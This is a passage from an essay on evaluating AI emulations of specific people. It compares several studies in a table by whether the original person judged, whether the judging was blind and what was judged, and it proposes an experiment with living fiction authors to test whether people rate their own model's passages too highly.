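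The person being imitated played in this game but never judged. The judges also had to identify who was talking, not whose plan for the elephant was better. That suits the question Wellyanto and colleagues were asking, but it doesn't measure the quality of a plan, which can be terrible even if the speaker sounds exactly like a friend.

Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a volunteer. Models trained on the volunteer's messages better captured everyday style, while models that could look up past messages better captured personal opinions and preferences. An emulation can therefore match a person's style without matching their opinions, and people who judge emulations of themselves by style may accept one that misstates their views.

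### The missing combination

To test how far an original's grades can be trusted, the original has to be a judge, the judging has to be blind, and the question has to be about quality. None of these cases has all three:

| Case | Did the original judge? | Did the judges know which text was the machine's? | What did they judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues' experts | No | No, but they knew that four in five were | Likeness |
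| Dennett, in Vice | Yes | Yes | A mixture of quality and agreement |
| Mann and colleagues | Yes | The evaluation was informal | Quality, style and novelty |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | No | No | Quality and likeness, separately |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Likeness |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | No | No | Identity |

The fiction experiment would need the smallest change. The researchers could ask the living authors among the 50 to judge unlabelled passages from a model trained on their own work, a model trained on another author's work and a human imitator, then compare their marks with those of the trained writers. If an author rated their own model's passages higher than the other judges did, without mistaking the passages for their own writing, that would show a resemblance effect.

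Such an experiment would still not test whether writers overlook a model's errors when they share them. A model may copy a novelist's bad habits, but a passage of fiction doesn't depend on a theorem that the novelist has misremembered. Testing this would require models trained on researchers' writing and questions with answers that somebody else could check.
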